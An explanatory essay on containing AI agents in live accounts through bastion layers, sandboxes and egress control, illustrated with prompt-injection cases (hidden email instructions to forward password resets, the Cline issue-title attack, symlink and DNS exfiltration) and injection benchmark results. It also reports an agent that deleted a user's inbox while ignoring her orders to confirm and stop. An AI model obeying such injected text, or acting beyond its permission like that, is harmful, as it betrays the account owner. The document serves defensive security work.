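# Bastion layers and sandboxes for AI agents that use live web accounts

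## Bastion hosts, AI agents and logged-in accounts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools or a web browser, choosing and carrying out steps towards a task. To answer someone's email, move a meeting or order groceries, the agent works in live accounts, which are real accounts on web services where sent messages cannot be recalled and payments take real money. It acts with the account owner's authority. It also reads text written by strangers, any of which may be aimed at the agent.

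One way to contain the risk is to run the agent in a sandbox, which limits its access to files, processes and the network, and to force everything it reads, sends and does through a bastion layer. The bastion layer is trusted software that the agent can't control. It holds the passwords and tokens and exposes only selected data and actions. It is named after the bastion host, a hardened computer that all traffic between an untrusted network and a protected one must pass through.

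### The bastion host and its relatives

Marcus Ranum's paper *Thinking About Firewalls* is the usual source for the term "bastion host". The paper is often dated 1990, but a 1994 firewall guide from NIST, the US standards institute, lists it as a conference paper from April 1993. Ranum took the word from castles, where bastions are the heavily fortified points that overlook critical areas. He defined a bastion host as a system that the firewall's administrator has identified as "a critical strong point in the network's security". It gets extra attention, perhaps including regular audits and modified software.

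The case for a bastion host rests on what Ranum called the zone of risk, roughly the set of machines an outsider can reach. If an office connects its network straight to the internet, the zone includes every machine in the office, and all of them have to be secure. Ranum observed that a network of any size has at least a few hosts that even an unskilled attacker could break into. A bastion host in front shrinks the zone to one machine. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, adds that protecting one host very strongly is easier and cheaper than protecting them all. Ranum conceded that this makes the network's security depend on a single host.

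In a dual-homed gateway, the bastion host has one connection to the internet and one to the private network, and the administrator disables packet forwarding between them. Traffic then crosses only if a proxy, a program on the bastion host, relays it. A proxy has to parse the protocol it relays, so it can apply finer rules than a filter that checks only addresses and ports. In an example from the NIST guide, a file-transfer proxy can allow incoming files and block outgoing ones. *Firewalls and Internet Security, the Second Hundred (Internet) Years* repeats the requirement in Cheswick and Bellovin's textbook that all traffic pass through such a choke point, and that the device control and log that traffic.

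The weak spot of this gateway is that an intruder with administrator rights could turn forwarding back on and open the whole private network. On the Unix machines of the time, this took changing a single kernel variable. Ranum called a firewall in that state "destroyed" rather than merely broken into, and thought the worst outcome was a complete compromise that left no trace of how it had happened. Business Communications Review (1994) therefore advised keeping few or no user accounts on the bastion host, and sending its logs to another machine, a printer or a write-once disk so that an intruder couldn't erase them.

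Ranum also wrote that a firewall administrator can either prohibit everything not expressly permitted or permit everything not expressly prohibited. He thought the first approach was safer because it assumes the administrator doesn't know where all the holes are, but he expected users to see it as a hindrance.

People confuse several related devices with the bastion host. One is the jump server, which cloud providers often call a "bastion". It is a hardened machine that an administrator logs in to first, then uses to open a session on the servers behind it. A jump server controls who gets in and keeps a record, but once the session is open it mostly passes the traffic along. If the administrator tunnels an encrypted connection through it, it can't inspect the contents.

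A screened subnet, which most people now call a DMZ, is a small network between the internet and the private one. Machines on either side can reach the hosts inside it, while routers block traffic that would run straight across. Bastion hosts often sit there. (The glossary in the NIST guide also calls this zone a "sand box", some way from today's meaning.)

The guard is less well known and closer to what an agent needs. Shirey defines it as a gateway between two information systems under different security policies, trusted to mediate the transfer of data between them. A guard checks the content that passes through it, whereas a firewall mainly limits which services may communicate. Engineers built the first guards in the late 1970s for classified systems. One early guard exported email from such a system only after a person had reviewed it. A later mail guard checked addresses against an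 approved list, compared security labels, filtered attachments by type and required digital signatures. Even customers disputed how far such checks could be relied on, and Shirey's entry for "high-assurance guard" consists mainly of a US Army general's remark that the phrase is an oxymoron. A bastion layer for agents sits where a bastion host would, and much of its checking is based on the guard's.

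Some limits of firewalls carry over too. A firewall can't stop traffic that goes round it, as when an employee in the 1990s used a modem. Insiders can also tunnel through it. Ranum had tunnelled ordinary internet traffic through a firewall, and he pointed out that an insider with a helper outside could run a remote login over domain-name lookups. The NIST guide warns that a firewall generally can't stop a "data-driven attack", in which somebody mails or copies something to an internal machine, which then executes it.

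### How an agent gets into an account

An agent can use a web account through the service's API, an interface meant for programs. The user approves the connection once, on the service's own page. The service then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent's software sends with each request. Tokens usually carry scopes, which are named permissions that the service sets, so a token may allow the agent to read a calendar but not send mail. The service can also revoke the token or let it expire without changing the user's password.

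Many services offer no API to ordinary customers, or one that covers only part of what the website does. The agent uses these services through a browser. The user logs in with a password and perhaps a code from a phone, and the service opens a session and sends the browser a cookie containing the session's identifier. The browser then attaches the cookie to every request it makes to that site. The service treats any request with a valid cookie as the user's, no matter who or what caused it.

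A session cookie normally has no equivalent of a scope. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a hotel confirmation in a mailbox. The task requires one search and one message, but the session lets the agent read all the mail, email anyone as the user, delete the archive, or add a rule that quietly forwards every new message elsewhere. This is ambient authority, meaning power that a program can use merely because it runs in a session that has it, without naming or requesting it. The power extends beyond mail because other services send their password-reset links and one-time codes to the mailbox. Some services ask for the password again before the most sensitive changes, which reduces this authority a little. Tokens don't automatically solve the problem. If a token has every available scope and the agent's software attaches it to every call, it gives nearly as much ambient authority as a session.

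This can go wrong without any attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). She had told it to confirm before acting, but it started mass-deleting messages in her inbox. Although she sent it orders to stop from her phone, it kept going until she ran to the computer. Her instruction did not restrict the agent's access to the inbox, so it could still delete messages if the model failed to follow the instruction.

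### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that makes the model follow the text's instructions instead of the user's. It works because a language model takes in everything, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and any email the agent opens, as one stream of text. Training makes models give more weight to some parts of the stream than to others, but nothing enforces the ranking. Language models so far have no equivalent of a database's ability to keep a query strictly apart from what a visitor types into a form. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In 1990s terms this is a data-driven attack, except that the hostile data can now be an ordinary sentence instead of a program.

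Norm Hardy described the underlying fault in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A company's compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. The compiler applied a permission from the company to a file name from the user, because it had no way to tie each permission to its intended purpose.

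An agent in a logged-in account is in the same position. Its authority comes from the user, its instructions may come from anyone who can get text in front of it, and the web service detects only a valid session. Krebs on Security describes a January 2026 attack on the AI coding assistant Cline, to which the security firm grith.ai applied Hardy's term. Cline's developers used a model to sort incoming issues on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Anyone could open an issue, and its title went to the model without an adequate check. On January 28 an attacker opened one whose title resembled a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package from a particular repository. By exploiting several other vulnerabilities as well, the attacker got a malicious package into Cline's nightly release, and OpenClaw was installed on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

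The same kind of trick also works on agents that use a person's own browser. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that researchers at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 took over several of these agents with calendar invitations, emails and social media posts.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

In June 2025, Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, offered a rule of thumb for when prompt injection can lead to data theft. The danger arises when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. In a passage that Krebs on Security quotes, he warned that an attacker "can easily trick" such an agent into fetching private data and sending it out.

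To prevent data theft, a designer needs to remove only one of the three ingredients. If the agent reads only text that the user wrote, an attacker cannot send it instructions. If it has no private data, there is nothing to leak. If it has no outlet, even an attacker with full control of the model cannot get the data out.

An ordinary mailbox supplies the whole combination by itself, because anyone who knows the address can put text into it, the archive is private, and the account can send messages. Removing any of these would also remove most of what people want from an email agent. Other ways for data to leave are easy to overlook. For example, if the agent's browser loads an image from a web address that contains stolen text, the request sends that text to the server hosting the image.

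The rule covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete a folder, accept a meeting or buy something can do harm inside the account, even if the agent has no way to send data out.

### Least privilege, complete mediation and the reference monitor

The standard requirements for containing this sort of program date from 1975, when Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed a set of design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Two of those principles apply directly to logged-in agents. One is least privilege, which means that every program should run with the smallest set of privileges its job requires. The hotel search above badly violates this principle, because the job requires only one message and the session gives the agent access to the whole account.

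Complete mediation means that the system must check every access to every object for authority. For each request in a session, a web service checks only that the cookie is valid and that the user may do what the request asks. It has no information about the task, so it can't distinguish the search the user wanted from the forwarding rule a stranger wanted. Another component has to check requests against the task, and it has to sit where the agent can't avoid it.

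James Anderson had described such a component three years earlier, in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. He called it a reference monitor, and the mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

- The system invokes it on every access, with no way round.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

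In 1994, NIST similarly advised firewall buyers to look for a design simple enough to understand and verify as correct.

These requirements rule out the easiest safety measure, which is to tell the model to police itself. A program that the agent has written and started can act without calling the model again, so the model doesn't see every access. The attacker's text is part of the model's input, so designers have to plan for tampering. And nobody can completely analyse a network with billions of parameters. A model that refuses bad instructions doesn't do the job Anderson described, but it is still very useful because it lowers the number of attacks that reach the next line of defence.

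### How often injection still works

Published success rates for prompt injection have dropped quickly, and one could object that all this machinery is excessive if attacks hardly ever succeed. In July 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic claimed that the model's largest gains in agent safety were against prompt injection in coding, computer use and browser use. According to The Space Lab's summary, *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), attacks in the browser test succeeded 3.70% of the time against the model alone with its thinking mode on. With a set of safeguards called "auto mode", none succeeded across 129 scenarios. Auto mode scans what the model reads for signs of injection, and a separate classifier reviews risky actions before they execute.

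Zero out of 129 is a good result, but the sample is fairly small. The scenarios aren't a random sample of all the attacks that matter, because attackers look for whatever the test left out. Even if they were, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3% (the usual 95% bound).

The same system card reports a broader benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,130 distinct attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. It measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the comparison with other developers' models. The table also includes two older results. One is from a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5 with "very strong" attacks, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt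 injections better than rivals*. The other is from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat analysed. The tests differ in difficulty, so only the rows from the 28-scenario benchmark can be compared with each other.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
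| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | not given | 16.5% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan, 28 scenarios | not given | 20.0% within 15 | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |

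Repeated attempts can greatly raise an attacker's chance of success. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but with a graphical interface the attacker had usually succeeded by the 200th attempt, and safeguards only reduced that success rate to 57.1%. Against Opus 4.5, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 99%, so presumably some set-ups withstand nearly every attack while others fail early. An attacker who can find the weak set-ups will do better than the average success rate.

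Attack success rates also depend on what is counted. In an earlier browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker, one that adjusts to what has worked, 100 attempts in each environment. It reported that 8.0% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. The 63% in the table comes from a different test and measures how often at least one of 100 attempts worked, so it can't be compared directly with those figures.

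Nearly all the browser figures come from one developer testing its own models, which it has an incentive to present as secure. Sellers of security products have the opposite incentive. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark by one such seller, PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on frontier models from every provider. I would give more weight to the trend in the Gray Swan results, which is clearly good, than to either side's headline number.

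An attack success rate of 0.2% per attempt is still too high to trust the model with an account. Hostile emails cost almost nothing to send, and at that rate, one read by 10,000 agents would hijack about 20 of them. The 0.2% figure is for the most resistant model in the comparison, against attacks that Gray Swan had already collected. The perfect browser score also depended on checks outside the model, which covered what it read and what it was about to do. A bastion layer also puts its checks outside the model, but Anthropic's action check is a classifier, so it can make mistakes too.

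## How a bastion layer for agents works, compared with a network bastion host

Suppose Ruth asks her AI agent to move her Wednesday flight to Thursday and tell her sister. The agent needs her mailbox for the airline's confirmation, her calendar to see whether Thursday is free, and her airline account to make the change. A stranger has sent her an email with a few lines about cheap fares, followed by white text on a white background containing instructions for any agent reading it to forward the latest password-reset message to the stranger's address. The stranger can trigger such a message by clicking "forgot password" on the login page of a shop Ruth uses, then use the link in the forwarded message to set a new password and take over her account there.

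If the agent has Ruth's logged-in session, only the model's own judgement prevents it from misusing her accounts. With a bastion layer, the agent has no session and must send a request to the layer to read or change anything in her accounts.

### The path of one request

When an agent asks to search a mailbox, the form in which the request leaves the sandbox partly determines what the bastion layer can check. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, the agent's programs open ordinary network connections. A proxy intercepts each connection, identifies the program that opened it, and queries a policy engine with the destination, port and program. IronCurtain, a research prototype of a personal assistant, restricts the form of requests more tightly. Its agent writes small programs that can act on the outside world only by calling named functions such as "send email", with the recipient and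 subject as separate arguments.

The layer then has to establish whose request it is. It has to use an identity that someone bound to the agent beforehand, not what the request claims, because the stranger's text may have influenced any part of the request. Nylas, which sells a service that gives programs access to mailboxes and calendars, assigns every connected account an identifier and warns that the identifier alone doesn't authorise anything. It advises developers to create a separate identity for each agent and bind it to only the accounts that agent needs. Ruth's agent may have a label for itself and its task, but it has nothing it could use to pose as Ruth or as another agent.

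The layer then checks the call against its policy. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) explains why this check is needed even for tools that the agent may use. Once a model has read untrusted text, a call it produces is no evidence that the user wants that action with those arguments. IronCurtain's policy engine can allow a call, deny it or refer it to a person. Here it allows a search for mail from the airline. The agent learns the outcome but has no access to the system that decides it. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents' tool calls, requires that the agent be unable to change the policy or issue approvals.

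Only after approval does the layer attach Ruth's mail token and call the mail provider. The agent never receives the token.

The provider's reply goes to the layer first. Suppose the search finds both the airline's confirmation and the stranger's email, whose author deliberately mentioned the airline. A filter can reduce the confirmation to a booking reference, a flight number and a date, and it can withhold anything that looks like a password reset or a login code. The agent receives the remaining fields, and the layer doesn't have to reveal how many messages it withheld. Filtering does not make the reply safe, however. *Agenra* points out that a trusted retrieval tool can still return text that an attacker wrote. If the layer passes on the body of the stranger's email, the agent also receives the hidden instruction.

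Finally, the layer writes a record where the agent can't alter it. For each connection, OpenShell's log holds the destination, the port, the calling program and the decision, according to NVIDIA's *Which AI agent sandbox logs every file access and network call* (2026). To find out what happened in her mailbox, Ruth would also need a record of the action and the recipient.

If the hidden instruction reaches the model and the model obeys it, the agent asks the layer to search for password-reset messages. The layer refuses if the policy limits this task to mail from the airline and the sister. Without that limit, the agent may get a reset message, but it still has to send it to the stranger. A rule that requires Ruth's approval for mail to anyone outside her contacts stops the agent from sending it without her approval. Neither rule requires the layer to recognise the original email as an attack.

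Both rules depend on other people's work, though. *Agenra* notes that a monitor can't enforce a requirement missing from its policy. And if a compromised directory returns a wrong address, the monitor will follow its rule but approve the wrong person. For example, if a stranger had already got into Ruth's contact list, the layer could approve sending them the reset message.

### AgentSandbox

*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentSandbox, a complete design based on Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, including least privilege and complete mediation. AgentSandbox divides the assistant into two parts. A persistent agent keeps the user's long-term profile, which may include card numbers, addresses and preferences, and has no direct contact with outsiders. For each task, the system starts a new agent that deals with the outside services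 and disappears when the task is done. An injection that takes over this short-lived agent loses control when the task ends, so it can't stay in the assistant's memory and affect the next task.

In Ruth's case, the persistent agent would take her request and retrieve its stored information about her trip. A data minimizer would then pass on only what the task requires, such as the booking reference and her sister's address. It would withhold her card number unless the airline charged for the change. The short-lived agent would contact the airline through an input/output firewall, which converts incoming text into a fixed structure and checks outgoing messages for data that shouldn't leave. A response filter would examine the result before the persistent agent could use it. If the minimizer finds no justification for sharing a piece of data, the system can ask the user for one.

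Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker works through outside services and tools, and that the user's own agent and requests are benign. Ruth's mailbox belongs to her, but strangers can write to it, so her mail has to enter through the firewall and the short-lived agent, just as a reply from the airline does. If the persistent agent read her mail as part of her profile, any injection in it would reach the one place that holds everything.

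Zhang and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and workplace accounts. The attack was a planted message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. The main tests used the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared the design with four simpler defences. A tool filter removes tools that the task shouldn't need, a detector halts the agent when a classifier flags a possible injection, delimiters mark off the user's request, and the last defence repeats that request after each tool call. The table gives unweighted averages over the four groups of tasks, calculated from the published results.

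| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 58.8% | 44.4% |
| Tool filter | 71.2% | 60.1% | 8.9% |
| Injection detector | 36.6% | 18.5% | 6.8% |
| Delimiters | 75.7% | 66.5% | 28.0% |
| Repeated request | 85.7% | 68.3% | 27.3% |
| AgentSandbox | 82.0% | 65.0% | 4.3% |

AgentSandbox prevented about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and reduced ordinary task completion by only about two percentage points. The paper overstates this result in two places. It gives 58.84% as the average attack success rate without a defence, but that figure is the share of tasks completed under attack. It also says AgentSandbox had the lowest attack success rate in every group, but in banking and travel AgentSandbox let through 5.56% and 7.14% of attacks, and the detector let through none. However,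 the detector stopped the agent so often that most tasks failed.

The workplace group is closest to Ruth's situation because it covers email, calendar and files, and one of its injected tasks is to email a Facebook security code to the attacker. The attack success rate in this group fell from 26.67% to 0.83%, while the completion rate for ordinary tasks fell from 77.5% to 70%.

Such a design is easier to apply when the task doesn't require the tool an attacker wants to use, as in one of the paper's cases. A user asked for her total spending in a month, and the note field of one transaction contained an instruction to send money to a foreign account. The undefended agent sent $50. With AgentSandbox, the policy for the task didn't permit payments, so the call failed and the agent went back to adding up the spending. Ruth's agent has to send an email as part of its task, so its policy must allow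 email and check the recipient, and perhaps the text as well.

The evaluation used one fixed attack pattern, which nobody adapted to the defence. Zhang and colleagues got consistent results with two other models, o3-mini and GPT-4o mini, but all three models are old by now. A more basic concern is that the data minimizer is a prompted language model, and the short-lived agent, which also reads the outside text, is prompted to validate actions against the security policy. That part of the checking falls short of Anderson's reference monitor. The input/output firewall comes closer because it applies fixed rules.

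### Comparison with the bastion host

A bastion layer has a single entry point for the same reason a bastion host does. Ruth can't change how her mail provider or her airline handles a misled assistant, just as Ranum's administrator couldn't secure every machine in the office. In both cases, security depends on that one point, but a break-in may be worse for Ruth, because an intruder in the bastion layer would find working tokens for all her accounts.

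Hardening therefore matters at least as much as it did in the 1990s. IronCurtain limits file and network access even for the trusted programs that connect to the web services, so that a flaw in one does less damage. The old advice to send logs to another machine still holds, for the same reason. The layer's log also needs to separate the agent's actions from the user's, since the mail provider's own history may list both under Ruth's name.

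Like a bastion host, a bastion layer also lets an administrator revoke access in one place. Closing an account on the bastion host could shut a person out of the whole network behind it. Okta's *The AI security blind spot in your enterprise* claims that cutting off an agent at the company's agent gateway similarly takes one step, instead of new keys for every application. Revocation only prevents further actions, so if the reset message has already gone to the stranger, Ruth still needs to secure the shop account.

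The most obvious difference is that a bastion host mainly guards against outsiders, whereas the agent is inside from the start and Ruth has authorised it. Checking the agent's identity doesn't help much, because the authorised agent may still be following a stranger's instructions. IronCurtain's developer assumes that the model will be compromised or confused, and designs the system to handle the consequences.

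Attacks can also be carried in content that the layer has to allow. An office could work with a proxy that blocked all outgoing files, but Ruth's agent has to read and send mail. The stranger's text could lead the agent to email Ruth's sister that Ruth is stranded and needs money sent to a certain bank account. A rule about recipients would allow that email because her sister is an approved contact, and the email reveals no secret.

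The rules therefore have to be about what a request would do. A search for the confirmation and an order to forward the reset message can go to the same host and port, with the same kind of encryption and the same token, so a firewall rule about addresses and ports can't separate them. IronCurtain's named functions let its policy take into account, for example, whether a recipient is among the user's contacts. The mail guards used for classified systems were hard to get right even with fixed message formats and labelled data, and Ruth's mail has neither. IronCurtain tries to make the rules easier to write by having a language model translate plain English into enforceable policy before the agent runs, while other models generate test cases and check the result. Its developer admits that the outcome will never be perfect.

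### Ory's objection

Ory's *Dusting Off the Bastion Host* argues that the bastion host is the wrong model for controlling agents. It reports that worldwide searches for "bastion host" have risen by more than 30% in a year, which it takes as a sign that security teams are turning to a familiar tool. But it says a bastion host assumes traffic slow enough for people to review, and an agent can make dozens of calls before anyone has read the first line of the log. An agent can also bypass the host, because a shell command on the local machine or a change to a file never crosses the network boundary.

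The article also criticises companies that put all of an agent's tools behind one Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, protect that server with a single credential, and then trust everything behind it. MCP is a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

Ory proposes putting the checks in the agent's harness, the program that runs the model in a loop and carries out its tool calls. It sells a product that does this, so it has a reason to make the bastion host look outdated, although its article does advise readers to keep their existing network barriers. Ory (2026) announced the product's general availability in September, with support for 11 harnesses. According to Ory's introduction to the product, it only records what it would have blocked by default, and customers can switch on enforcement.

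Review slows an agent down mainly when a person does it, because software can check a request much faster than a model can produce one. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor at the edge of a sandbox that added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per web request. In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4.1 as the agent, written rules released 83% of the effects in runs without an attack. Kairos can hold a doubtful action while the agent carries on with a stand-in result. A second model or a person then decides whether to allow the action before anything becomes irreversible.

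The rules couldn't settle a minority of actions, and when Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse all of these, the agent completed 42.7% of ordinary tasks instead of 85.1%. Sending each of them to a person would bring back the bottleneck that Ory describes. Holding actions also reduced usefulness in a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, where tasks that continued past one held action retained 90% of their usefulness and those that continued past two or more retained 62%.

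Whether the agent has to use the bastion layer depends on where it runs. An agent on Ruth's own laptop may find a browser already logged in to her mail, and in that case Ory is right that a bastion on the network won't help. In a sandbox without her cookies and tokens, a local command can reach the mailbox only by sending a request through the layer. Ory's examples, shell commands and file writes, fit coding agents especially well because much of what needs protection from them is on the machine itself, whereas the harm with live accounts occurs at the web service.

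### Leaving no other route

This reply works only if the sandbox has no other way out. Kairos, for example, runs the agent in a small virtual machine and uses a firewall rule to redirect all its outbound traffic to a proxy, which decrypts the traffic for inspection. Tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all reach the monitor as the same kinds of file and network operations. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves unless the monitor releases it, whatever the agent does, provided that there are no unmonitored channels and that the host computer and the monitor work correctly. They also have to trust the company that supplies the model, because the proxy logs traffic to that company but doesn't block it. The guarantee doesn't cover escapes from the virtual machine or covert channels.

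On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%. In another benchmark, where a model rewrote each injection over six rounds to get past the defence, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with a published 52.4% for an undefended agent. These are good results for how well the monitor decides which actions to release, but they don't show that the sandbox has no other exit. The case for that rests mostly on the design. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no boundary to cross, and Hempel and colleagues connected the monitor through an adapter.

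Developers can easily be wrong when they claim that a control covers every path. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating-system gateway for agents' tool calls. Its author withdrew an earlier claim of "123 paths, 100% mediated" because six paths through the system-call interface, which programs use to request services from the operating system, had no check. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes a similar gap in IronClaw, an agent product that isolates tools when the agent calls them directly but not when it calls them through an MCP server. NemoClaw avoids most of this problem by putting the whole agent in the sandbox. Designers can add checks inside the sandbox for local actions that matter. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls while a tool is running and evaluates each one before the operating system executes it, so it can block a harmful step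 in an otherwise useful tool.

A sealed sandbox still needs checks on each tool, because a monitor at the edge has less information about what a request means. Kairos works with file paths, web destinations and the values in a request, whereas a check at the tool also has the name of the action and the role of each argument. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* reports a small demonstration in which an existing agent framework made an unauthorised payout in a mock payment system. The same call failed once a separate check compared it with the policy. None of 48 attempts to bypass the check succeeded, though these were the developer's own tests.

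Checks at the tool have the opposite weakness, and so does Ory's product. A harness can block the command that starts a script, but once the script is running, its requests can bypass the harness. The agent may also be able to reach the harness. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, harnesses often run in the same container as the files they work on, with the agent and its code next to the credentials. This is one reason Anthropic's managed service runs the harness separately from the sandbox. Hempel and colleagues regard checks at the boundary and at the tools as complementary.

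For Ruth, this means a sandbox whose only exit leads to the bastion layer, with separate checks behind it for mail, calendar and airline actions. Ory criticises an arrangement in which one MCP server uses one credential and nothing checks individual calls. That arrangement could have the same single exit, but it would still forward the password-reset message.

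## Isolating the agent's computer, browser and network connection

The sandbox must keep the agent away from Ruth's files, any browser that is already logged in, and the open internet, so that the agent can reach the outside only through the bastion layer. Strong protection in one of these areas doesn't make up for a gap in another. For example, a virtual machine with an open network connection would protect the files on her laptop but still let the agent send her mail to anyone.

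### What the sandbox shares with the host

The host is the computer that runs the sandbox, and its kernel is the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory and devices. The lightest kind of sandbox is a set of operating-system restrictions. The agent runs as an ordinary program, often under Ruth's own user account, and the kernel blocks its access to certain files or connections. Seatbelt on macOS works this way, as do Landlock and seccomp on Linux. A container gives the agent's programs their own view of the file system, the processes and the network, but those programs still call the host's kernel directly.

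gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is itself an ordinary program. It handles most system calls and makes a much smaller set of calls to the host. A small virtual machine, or microVM, has a complete kernel of its own and runs on virtual hardware, which a program called a hypervisor provides.

| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What a flaw can expose |
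|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel, file system, often the user's account | A missing rule exposes whatever it should have covered, and a kernel flaw exposes the whole machine |
| Container | Kernel | A kernel flaw exposes the host and every other container on it |
| gVisor | Kernel, through a narrow set of calls | A flaw in gVisor leaves the attacker in a confined process on the host, usually needing a second flaw |
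| Small virtual machine | Processor, hypervisor, a few virtual devices | A flaw in the inner kernel exposes only the sandbox, while one in the hypervisor or a virtual device can expose the host |

The damage from an escape also depends on what else is on the host. Ruth's laptop holds her logged-in browser and all her documents. If the bastion layer runs on the same host, an escape may expose the tokens for every account, which is a good reason to run the layer on a different machine. No sandbox limits what the agent does through the exit it is allowed to use.

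### Files that run outside the sandbox

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three controls that the company's AI Red Team, its in-house attackers, considers mandatory for coding agents: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the workspace (the folder for the current job), and blocking the agent's writes to configuration files wherever they are.

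The two rules about writing matter because some files take effect later, outside the sandbox. If an agent adds a line to the startup file of Ruth's command line, her computer will execute that line the next time she opens a terminal. Configuration files inside the workspace may also contain commands that often run outside the sandbox. These include hooks, which the agent's software runs on certain events, and commands that start MCP servers. NVIDIA would let a user approve some other writes outside the workspace, but not an agent's changes to its own configuration, which the user would have to make by hand.

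The red team also recommends six further controls:

- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Sandbox the whole development program and everything it starts, under a separate user account where possible.
- Use virtualisation to separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's.
- Ask the user every time an action would break the isolation, instead of once for all later cases.
- Inject secrets where they are needed without sharing them with the agent.
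- Replace or clean the sandbox regularly so that code and secrets don't pile up in it.

This ranking suits coding agents better than Ruth's agent. An agent that can read her browser's profile folder may be able to copy a logged-in session, and then use it directly if the mail provider is an allowed destination. For live accounts, blocking reads and withholding secrets should be mandatory too.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits, and a flaw that the security firm Wiz named GhostApproval shows why. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools left developers* reports that six coding assistants failed to keep agents in their workspace. A malicious project contained a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another file. The agent appeared to edit a harmless project file but actually wrote to a sensitive file elsewhere, such as the list of keys that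 can log in to the machine. Claude Code's model identified the real target in its reasoning, yet the prompt showed the user only an edit to "project settings.json". Windsurf wrote the change to disk before showing the accept and reject buttons.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw in their products. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit, although current versions of Claude Code resolve such links. An operating-system rule applies to the file actually being written, so it could have blocked the write regardless of what the prompt displayed.

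### Closing the network

Egress control limits which outside addresses traffic from the sandbox can reach, and it blocks all traffic by default. A firewall outside the sandbox drops every outgoing connection except those to a proxy, which in Ruth's case belongs to the bastion layer. A setting inside the sandbox that tells programs to use the proxy isn't enough, because the agent can write a program that ignores it. The firewall also has to cover both versions of internet addressing, IPv4 and IPv6, and every protocol, or the agent may be able to bypass the proxy.

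The proxy then compares each destination with a list of allowed domains. If Ruth's agent only needs her mail, calendar and airline account, the list can be empty, since the layer makes those connections itself. If the agent also compares fares, the list must include some websites. Domain names allow more precise rules than numerical addresses, because big hosting companies serve thousands of sites from the same addresses. But when a connection is encrypted, the proxy can read only the domain name that the program gives at the start, and on some shared hosting the program can then name a different site in the encrypted request. A proxy that decrypts traffic, like the one in Kairos, can compare the two names.

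For destinations not on the list, NVIDIA suggests asking the user for approval, while also keeping a company blocklist that the user can't override. It also warns that people who get many such requests start approving them without reading. If an agent reads strangers' mail, it's probably better to block unlisted destinations without asking, because a stranger may have chosen a domain that looks familiar to the user.

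Name resolution, the lookup that turns a domain name into a numerical address, can itself carry data out of the sandbox. If the agent looks up a name made of a stolen login code followed by the stranger's domain, the query carries the code to the stranger's name server, even if the firewall then refuses the connection. Ranum described the same trick in the 1990s. NVIDIA advises limiting lookups to designated, trusted resolvers, but this doesn't help if the trusted resolver forwards queries for any name. It is simpler to give the sandbox no name resolution and have the proxy look up only allowed names. The proxy should also refuse a name that resolves to an address on the home or company network, since a domain's owner can point the domain at any address.

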